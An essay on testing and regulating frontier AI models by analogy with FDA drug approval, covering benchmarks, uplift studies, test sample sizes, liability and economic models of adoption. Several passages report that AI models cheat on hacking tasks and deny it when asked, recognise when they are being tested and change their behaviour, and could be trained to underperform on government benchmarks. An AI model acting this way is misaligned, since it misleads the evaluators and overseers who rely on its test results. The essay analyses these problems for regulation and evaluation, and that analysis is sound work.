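Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They are easy to repeat and useful for comparing models, but the questions can leak into the training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Before 2020, no model did much better than guessing on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. By 2024, according to *Certified Safe*, the best model scored 90 percent, about the same as experts answering questions in their own subjects, and the test could no longer measure much further progress.

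Cheating also distorts scores. When AISI looked for cheating in five frontier models working on hacking tasks, it found that all five cheated and most denied it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An evaluator who missed the cheating would have overestimated both the models' hacking skill and their trustworthiness.

In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If they succeed, they have proved that it has a weakness, but if they fail, it may still be unsafe because they may not have thought of the right attack. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial institutions went through before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

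Human-uplift studies come closest to clinical trials. Researchers randomly assign some people to use an AI model and others to use only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a task. To study the risk of biological weapons, they have to substitute a harmless laboratory task, so the result is a kind of surrogate endpoint.

These studies also reverse the incentives of a drug trial. A drug company has to show that its product has an effect, so a trial that is too small will probably fail, at the company's expense. An AI developer wants to show that its model gives would-be attackers no extra help, and a trial that is too small will probably find none. Suppose 6 of 20 people succeed with the model and 3 of 20 without it. That difference could easily be chance, and the developer might report no significant uplift. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, chance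 would produce so large a gap less than once in a thousand times.

An AI regulator could adapt the FDA's rule for Covid-19 vaccines, which required the lower end of the confidence interval for efficacy to be above 30 percent. The regulator could require the upper end of the interval for uplift to be below some limit, say 10 percentage points. In the small study the interval runs from about −10 to +40 points, so the developer would have to recruit more people to narrow it.

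### Models that recognise a test

Researchers often hide from patients whether they are getting the drug or a placebo, because expectations can affect results. But a patient's liver doesn't process a drug differently because the patient is in a trial, whereas signs that an AI model is being tested can change the behaviour that evaluators want to measure.

In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation company Apollo Research said that AI models had quickly become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, with the rate rising from 1 or 2 percent of cases in one Anthropic model to 20.6 percent in later experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour increased when this recognition was suppressed and decreased when it was strengthened. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months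 Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that the model's awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for another recent model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for not estimating how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A regulator would need both estimates to use the audit.

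A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when peralice added one sentence to tell it that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

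Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. This may be compatible with Peralice's finding, because Peralice's sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

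A regulator can't fix this by adding a standard safety margin to every result, because the size and direction of the error vary between models. A better approach is to make the test look like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, takes recent conversations between users and an existing model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them. This should make the test harder for the model to recognise and the questions more typical of real use. But people had those conversations with an older model, so the method will tend to miss anything they start doing only when a more capable model is available.

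### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a model fails dangerously in a fraction p of its uses. If test runs are independent and typical of real use, the chance of no dangerous failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in 2,995 runs is just under 5 percent. A developer that sees no failures in that many runs can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free runs needed for 95 percent confidence is 3 divided by the rate to be ruled out.

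| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Daily failures at that rate, with 10 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 10 |

Wardell and Lasagna's figure of about 3,000 patients to detect a one-in-a-thousand side effect comes from the same arithmetic. An AI developer can run 3 million short tests, which is more than the number of patients any drug company could enrol. Tests that give AI agents long tasks cost far more. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes rising computing costs as one of the pressures on outside testers.

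The calculation is wrong if the tests differ from real use. Suppose the model fails in 1 percent of real uses, but recognises nine test runs out of ten and never fails those. It will then fail only 1 test run in 1,000. A developer with 2,995 clean runs would believe it had ruled out failure rates above 1 in 1,000, but the runs would rule out only real-use rates above 1 in 100. If the model recognised every test, it would never fail one, so clean runs would not rule out any failure rate in real use.

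The same can happen even if the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. If 1 percent of real requests are of a kind the testers left out, and the model fails on a fifth of those, it will fail on average once in every 500 uses, no matter how many tests it passes.

Deliberate misuse is worse still, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version gets through. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 3,000 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. A script can make that many attempts automatically, so a failure rate that would be reassuring for ordinary users may offer little protection against an attacker.

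Drug trials have a milder version of these problems. The patients who enrol are often healthier than those who take the drug later, but human bodies are similar enough that the results are usually still informative.

### How the FDA is approaching generative AI

The FDA already has to decide whether some AI products work, because software that diagnoses or treats disease can count as a medical device. It has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, though most are not generative, according to MedTech Dive. In August 2026 its device centre published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper proposes no new requirements.

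It does concede that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for testing a representative sample to be practical, as RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports. Reviewers of ordinary software rely on such testing.

The paper therefore borrows from how societies license doctors. A device would first take benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge and safety. Its maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, as Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The maker could run the device on past patients' records, run it alongside doctors without letting it affect their decisions, or carry out a new clinical study. The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative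 AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require.

The comparison with doctors has limits. An exam predicts a doctor's competence partly because someone who can answer hard questions can nearly always answer easy ones, but AI models are less consistent. A flaw in a model could also produce the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, while a doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients.

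The FDA's approach is clearer than most proposals for frontier AI about who has the burden of proof. The company selling the finished device has to show that it works for its intended use, whoever made the underlying model. Developers of general models could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about them. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA what is in the capsule without telling the drug company that uses it. Filing the information would not authorise the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

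The FDA judges a particular use, which gives it a definite claim to test, so an efficacy requirement makes sense. Device makers would still need to detect when a supplier changed the underlying model, and the agency has asked how they should do so. But this approach can't address dangers unrelated to the device. A model that excels at summarising medical records might also excel at breaking into hospitals' computers, and nobody reviewing the records tool would have reason to check.

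The FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks if companies monitor their devices more closely after sale, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices before but has been reluctant to make it.

### What carries over from drug trials

Several features of drug testing would be useful for AI even if regulators could not block releases. The simplest is registration, in which the developer states in advance what it will measure and what result would count as a failure. Otherwise the developer can keep testing until it gets a good result, and could report only that one. A model with a 50 percent chance of passing each of five independent versions of a test has a 97 percent chance of passing at least one.

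Outsiders also need access to the data. The FDA sees the results of a company's trials and can reanalyse them. AI testers would need similar access to complete results, including failures, and enough time with the model to run their own experiments. Some testers told Axios they were getting far less time before release than they used to.

Incident reporting could be better at measuring how often things go wrong with AI than with drugs. The FDA's voluntary reports missed most of the deaths from Vioxx, and they don't show how many people took a drug without harm. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record both failures and total use, so it could calculate a failure rate. Privacy rules would limit what it could share, and developers get no records from open-weight models running on other people's computers. Carpenter and Ezell warn that reporting systems for drugs took decades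 to build.

Whether anyone notices an incident depends on how well people can monitor AI agents, often by using another model to review their actions and reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December report from AISI, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. That is a reason to be wary of accepting weaker tests before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

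Staged release resembles the three phases of a drug trial, in which a few dozen people take the drug before thousands do. A developer could give a model to a limited group and widen access only if nothing went badly wrong. Three million uses without a serious failure would then be evidence from real rather than simulated use. The first users may be more careful than later ones, and probably include fewer criminals, so some dangers would appear only after access widened. The developer of a closed model could still withdraw it at that point, but copies of an open-weight model would remain on other people's computers.

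## What approval rules would do to the pace and direction of AI development

Requiring developers to pass tests before releasing a model would also affect which models they built and how soon people could use them. In the drug and device studies, approval raised the cost of testing, delayed products, left some companies unsure what evidence they needed, and drew research towards products that were quick to prove. AI developers would face all four effects, but in different proportions. Testing would probably take a smaller share of their budgets than clinical trials take of a drug company's, but each month of delay would cost them much more than it costs a drug company.

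### The price of the tests

Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments a company has to run beforehand, not from the regulator's decision. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the 1962 amendments roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. To double the cost of an AI model that takes $500 million to develop, tests would have to cost another $500 million.

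Most tests should cost far less than that. A human-uplift study with 400 participants, at an assumed $5,000 each, would cost $2 million, or 0.4 percent of the development budget. Automated tests become expensive when the regulator wants to rule out rare failures. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. Those runs would cost $30,000 if each were a short question costing one cent, but $60 million, or 12 percent of the budget, if each were a long task for an AI agent costing $20. These prices are only illustrative, but the burden depends on how rare a failure the regulator wants to rule out and how long each test takes.

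That $60 million would more than double the costs of a developer whose model cost $50 million. In Thomas's study, strict drug rules also hurt small companies most, and in Rogers's, inexperienced companies gained most when the FDA loosened device rules. But training a frontier AI model already costs too much for small companies, so a rule limited to the most capable models would exclude few companies that could otherwise compete. It would exclude many more if training became cheap, or if the rule also covered every company that adapts someone else's model.

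### A month out of four

Suppose a drug has 12 years of patent left when its maker applies for approval, and the FDA takes ten months to decide. The company loses 10 of its 144 months of protected sales, or 7 percent. A frontier model leads the market for much less time. OpenAI fully launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. If a model would otherwise lead the market for four months, a 30-day wait for approval would take away a quarter of that time.

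| Time at the top without a review | Share lost to a 30-day wait | Share lost to three months | Share lost to ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 33% | All | All |
| 4 months | 25% | 75% | All |
| 12 months | 8% | 25% | 83% |
| 12 years (drug patent) | 0.7% | 2% | 7% |

At the FDA's usual speed, many frontier models would be obsolete before anyone could buy them.

The table assumes that the next model arrives on the same date with or without the wait, and that a model earns nothing once a better one exists. If a model instead keeps earning half as much for another eight months, the 30-day wait costs 12.5 percent of its sales rather than 25 percent. If government testers work while the developer is still finishing its own tests, the wait may cost nothing. If every competitor also has to wait 30 days, each still has the best model for four months, and the public gets every model a month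 later.

That one-month lag could grow, depending on what the developer can do in the meantime. Developers now use their own models for much of their programming and research. Under a rule that covers only public release, they could keep using the new model to build its successor, and the public would stay about a month behind. *Certified Safe*'s proposal to require permission before training could delay the successor too. If a generation normally takes four months and permission adds one, a developer would complete about five generations in two years instead of six. The gap would widen if each generation sped up work on the next.

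Requiring approval before release also gives developers a reason to keep their best models for internal use. Unlike an unapproved drug, which earns its maker nothing, an unapproved AI model can still do valuable work inside the company.

### Competitors who don't have to wait

While a drug company waits for FDA approval, its patent stops anyone else from selling the same compound. AI developers have no equivalent protection, because a competitor can train a different model with much the same abilities. Developers are therefore reluctant to test for longer than their competitors do.

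Suppose two developers share a market, and careful testing takes two months. If both test, each earns $50 million. If only one tests, its rival gets to market first and earns $70 million, while the developer that tests earns $20 million. If neither tests, accidents drive some customers away and each earns $45 million. Each developer makes more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them. A rule that forced both to test would raise each developer's earnings to $50 million. Drug companies gain less from such a rule because their patents already protect them from the most direct competition.

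But the rule has this effect only if it covers every developer the customers could switch to, and open-weight models are not far behind. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, the best of them have trailed the best closed models on its general index of ability by an average of four months since January 2026. AISI put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind on 3 December, and the best American one about six.

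These estimates may understate how far open-weight models lag. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

A regulator that blocked a dangerous closed model would therefore gain three to ten months before anyone could download something similar. That time is useful if people spend it fixing their software, but it may not be enough, since even a published fix takes time to reach users. In an October report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

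The alternatives may also be more dangerous than the model the regulator is holding back. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an earlier model from the same Chinese company, Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation. Mulligan similarly found that people waiting for an approved drug treatment turn to unregulated substitutes.

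Suppose a review cuts serious incidents with a closed model from two per million uses to one, while an open-weight model causes ten. If more than one in nine users switch to the open-weight model because of the review, total harm goes up.

A thirty-day wait shouldn't drive that many people away. It is shorter than any of these estimates of the gap, so the last approved model would usually still be better than anything a customer could download. With a ten-month wait, it probably wouldn't be. The risk of losing customers to downloadable models is therefore a stronger argument against copying the FDA's timetable than against having a review at all.

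### Standards that change with every model

Stern found that the first medical device of a new type spent about a third longer in review than the second. A device company faces that extra delay once, and later devices of the same type benefit. Nearly every frontier model is new in some important respect, so AI developers could face the delay with each release.

Even an unlikely long delay can noticeably increase a developer's expected loss. Suppose a new model would lead the field for four months, and its developer expects a 30-day wait nine times out of ten and a six-month wait the tenth time. The average wait is only a month and a half, but the six-month wait would use up the entire lead. The expected loss is therefore 32.5 percent of the lead, compared with 25 percent if the wait were always 30 days.

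Uncertainty about the law may also discourage research before anyone applies for approval. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after it became possible that product liability would be extended. That study concerned lawsuits, and patents are only a rough measure of research, but AI developers have at least as much reason to worry about what a regulator might do as implant makers had to worry about liability.

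Publishing a standard would help, though some delay would remain. In the economic model in *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020), a regulator who expects outsiders to judge the decision afterwards limits or delays approval even when no new evidence is coming. Officials who approved an AI model that later caused a disaster would probably be judged very harshly, so this incentive should be at least as strong for AI as for drugs.

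### What developers would choose to build

Cancer researchers ran more trials where results came quickly. An approval rule for AI would similarly favour products that are easy to test, such as a tool with one purpose or a model that answers short questions. It would discourage agents that work unsupervised for days, because each test takes long to run. It would also discourage releasing a model's weights, because the developer would have to account for everything other people might do to the model.

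Some of this would be intended. A developer that has to show its safeguards work will spend more on them. If hacking ability triggers a review, as under the June 2026 executive order, developers may also try to build models that are bad at hacking but good at other things. But they could also avoid the review by teaching a model to do badly on the government's benchmark, which wouldn't make anyone safer.

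A rule can also lead developers to neglect harms that take a long time to appear. A 30-day test might detect that a model helps people write computer viruses, but it couldn't detect that students who use it for years learn less. If only the first harm can delay a release, developers have little reason to spend money addressing the second. Drug regulation had the opposite problem, since it discouraged drugs whose benefits took years to prove.

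*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing technologies whose harms are uncertain. It finds that a government's best policy depends on how large the possible harm is relative to the benefits, and that spreading research across different approaches can be the wrong choice.

### How approval changes what companies submit

Companies abandon most drugs before the FDA decides on them. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) reports that companies had submitted only 2,789 of the 16,723 drugs with reliable records of human testing, or one in six. The paper models how a company that knows more than the regulator about its product decides whether to test it, submit it or give up.

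Suppose half of all companies have private evidence about their products equivalent to three successes in ten trials, and the other half have evidence equivalent to two in ten. The regulator can't tell them apart, and requires an expected success rate of at least 32 percent. Each company runs one more trial in public. A success raises the expected rate to 4 in 11, or 36 percent, for the stronger products, but only to 3 in 11, or 27 percent, for the weaker ones. The products that succeed average just under 33 percent, so the regulator approves them all, even though two in five are below its standard.

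Now suppose only a third of the companies have the stronger product. The average among those that succeed falls to 31 percent, and the regulator can no longer approve everything after one success. It may ask for a second trial, which holds up products that were already good enough. Regulators have had little chance to build confidence in frontier models, so this kind of needless delay is a real risk for AI.

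The effect on small companies depends on how long testing lasts. Small companies find trials more expensive and are tempted to apply after the first success, so the regulator is more suspicious of their early applications. It therefore refuses more good products from small companies and approves more bad ones from large companies. After long testing the pattern reverses, because a small company that has kept paying for trials presumably believes in its product. FDA records gave some support to this reversal for type I errors (approvals of bad products).

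Carpenter and Ting's model implies that small developers would suffer most of the wrongful refusals if AI reviews are short. But the model assumes that the regulator sees every trial, and a regulator would not see every test that AI developers run privately.

### Paying for harm instead of asking permission

A government could let developers release whatever they like and make them pay for any damage. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares this policy with requiring approval before release and with forcing withdrawal afterwards. In its model, people keep learning about a product once it is on sale.

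Liability can discourage useful products when most of the benefit goes to people other than the seller. Suppose an AI model has an even chance of turning out good or bad. If it is good, society gains $100 million, of which the developer earns $40 million. If it is bad, society loses $60 million, and the developer has to pay for all of it. On average, society gains $20 million from a release but the developer loses $10 million, so the developer doesn't release the model.

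Henry and colleagues conclude that when a product's maker captures little of its benefit, a regulator should approve it leniently and protect the maker from lawsuits. When the maker captures most of the benefit, the regulator should apply stricter standards and use liability to discourage excessive experimentation. AI could well belong in the first group, since a model that speeds up medical research benefits far more people than pay for it.

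However, they assume that the damage stops when the regulator withdraws the product. That is roughly true of a closed model that gives bad advice, but withdrawal can't undo a catastrophe or recall an open-weight model. They also cite aircraft as an example of lenient approval backed by strong liability. Boeing's 737 MAX, they note, passed its tests in less than two years, while an average drug takes twelve years from its first laboratory tests to approval. But two of those aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, so the example is weak support for the approach.

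Liability also works badly if developers are too optimistic. Suppose a model would earn its developer $500 million but might cause $10 billion of damage, for which the developer would be fully liable. If the developer puts the chance of that damage at 1 percent, it expects to pay $100 million, so it releases the model. If the regulator puts the chance at 10 percent, it expects $1 billion of damage, which is more than the model would earn. And if the damage does happen, the developer may not have $10 billion to pay for it.

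*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that a tax on expected harm could correct this only if the regulator knew what each developer believed, and developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. In the paper's model, the best policy for a risky system is to require a trial release to a limited number of users, then approve or withdraw it based on the results. The paper quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that the only way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". The trial release somewhat weakens his argument, because a developer can learn a good deal by shipping to a few people first.

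A trial release doesn't help when a model's first release can't be reversed. The regulator then has to permit the model if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm, and forbid it otherwise.

The case for approval here also depends on whose beliefs are right. Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs and assume that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator. If the regulator is wrong, approval will block good models. Guerreiro and colleagues have also changed their conclusions since the 2023 version of the paper, in which they found that compulsory testing or approval was not enough by itself and recommended combining testing with liability.

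### Why faster progress can be a reason to wait

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. They divide the economy into sectors that differ in how much damage a disaster would do. In the safest sectors of their example, the damage would exactly cancel what the new technology produces. Their formula implies that these sectors should adopt it when:

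Q − 1 > μλη / (ρ − g)

- Q is the quality of the new technology relative to the old one.
- μ is the probability that the technology will cause a disaster at some point. It starts at 20 percent.
- λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if there is going to be one, set at 5 percent.
- η is the chance that a sector could not stop using the technology afterwards, set at 50 percent.
- ρ − g is the discount rate minus the growth rate of the old technology, or 4 percent minus 2 percent.

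With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.25, so the new technology has to be 25 percent better than the old one before even the safest sectors should use it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the two start out equally good, so at first no sector should adopt the new one. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so μ falls to 13 percent after ten years and 8 percent after twenty, while the new technology's lead over the old one grows.

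If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the safest sectors should start using it after about 18 years, and every sector should be using it after about 40. If it improves 1.8 points a year faster, the safest sectors should start after about nine years, but the riskiest should wait almost 60.

The riskiest sectors wait longer because a more capable technology does more damage. In those sectors, the damage from a disaster would be five times the value of what the technology produces. No advantage in quality can justify adoption there until the probability of disaster falls below 14 percent with the slower rate of improvement, or below 2 percent with the faster rate. A few years' delay also matters less when the benefits will keep growing for a very long time.

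The long waits depend heavily on the assumed probabilities and on the assumption that people learn about the danger simply as time passes. Guerreiro and colleagues say Gans has shown that faster adoption can be better if people learn mainly by using the technology and can stop using it. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

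Acemoglu and Lensman's model also concerns where people use a technology, not when a developer releases it. One policy they examine would temporarily ban the technology from the sectors where it could do the most harm and allow it elsewhere. For AI, that might mean keeping a model out of power stations while letting people use it to write software. Such a ban would offer little protection against a model that can attack power stations from outside.

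### Setting a threshold when one error may be catastrophic

The FDA usually accepts a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug passes a trial by luck, whether the drug treats a mild illness or a fatal one. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the chance should be if the aim were to minimise the total harm to patients. The working-paper version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the expected harm from a trial, assuming that a drug is as likely to work as not:

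½c₁(Nα + n) + ½Nc₂(β + γn)

- c₁ is the harm to each patient from the side effects of a useless drug, and c₂ is the harm from missing out on a good one.
- N is the number of patients with the disease, and n is the number who take the drug in the trial.
- α is the chance of approving a useless drug (a type I error), and β is the chance of refusing a good one (a type II error).
- γ is the share of a good drug's benefit that patients lose to delay for each person added to the treatment group. It is set at 0.004 percent, so a group of 1,000 costs 4 percent of the benefit.

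A larger trial makes a regulator less likely to approve a useless drug or reject an effective one, but patients wait longer. Using American data on death and disability, Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated c₁, the harm from a drug's side effects, at 0.07 for all drugs. They put c₂, the harm from the untreated disease, at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, which is nearly always fatal, and at 0.05 for prostate cancer. Their best policy for pancreatic cancer was to test the drug on 1,027 patients and accept a 27.9 percent chance of approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, it was to test on 2,414 patients and accept a 1.2 percent chance. The published version of the paper gives ranges for these chances of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

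The same reasoning applies to a frontier model, but the costs of the two errors may be much further apart. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C₁ the harm from approving a dangerous one, and C₂ the loss from refusing a safe one. Approval does less expected harm than refusal if p is below C₂/(C₁ + C₂). If refusing a safe model costs society $1 billion, the limits are:

| Harm from approving a dangerous model | Highest acceptable probability that it is dangerous |
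|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% |
| $100 billion | About 1% |
| $10 trillion | About 0.01% |

It would be hard to show that a model meets the last of these limits. Suppose 1 percent of models are dangerous, and a test catches nine in ten of them while passing 95 percent of safe ones. A model that passes still has a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous. That risk is acceptable if the worst outcome costs $100 billion, but ten times too high if it costs $10 trillion.

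The regulator could ask for more tests instead of refusing. If the harm would be $10 trillion, the remaining 0.1 percent chance of it is an expected loss of about $10 billion. A second, independent test that caught half of the remaining dangerous models would reduce that loss by about $5 billion, enough to justify a delay of nearly five months if each month costs $1 billion. But the two tests aren't independent if a model can recognise both of them as tests.

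As the possible harm grows, the acceptable probability approaches zero, and eventually the regulator would refuse every model. It would be strange to refuse every model because of a number nobody can estimate. Refusal may also prevent only part of the harm. If another developer would probably release an equally dangerous model, and refusal lowers the chance of disaster by only a tenth, then C₁ should be $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion, and the acceptable probability rises to about 0.1 percent.

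### What people lose by waiting

C₂ may also be much larger than $1 billion. Wardell estimated that the American delay in approving a beta-blocker led to 10,000 deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call this figure plausible but say nobody has confirmed it with more rigorous methods. Delaying AI could affect research on many diseases at once.

Suppose AI will eventually lead to medicines that save 100,000 lives a year. If all of those medicines arrived a month late, about 8,000 more people would die. But if only one new model were held back for a month, scientists could still use the models they already have. If the new model would make their research 10 percent faster, a month without it would set them back three days, and about 800 more people would die.

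The benefit of the review could easily be similar in size. If it removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people, it saves 1,000 lives on average. All these inputs are guesses, and doubling or halving any of them could reverse the answer.

A regulator could avoid much of the loss by letting medical researchers use the model under supervision while the public waits, much as the 2026 framework does for its "trusted partners". This would not work if the rule delayed training, because there would be no new model for the researchers to use.
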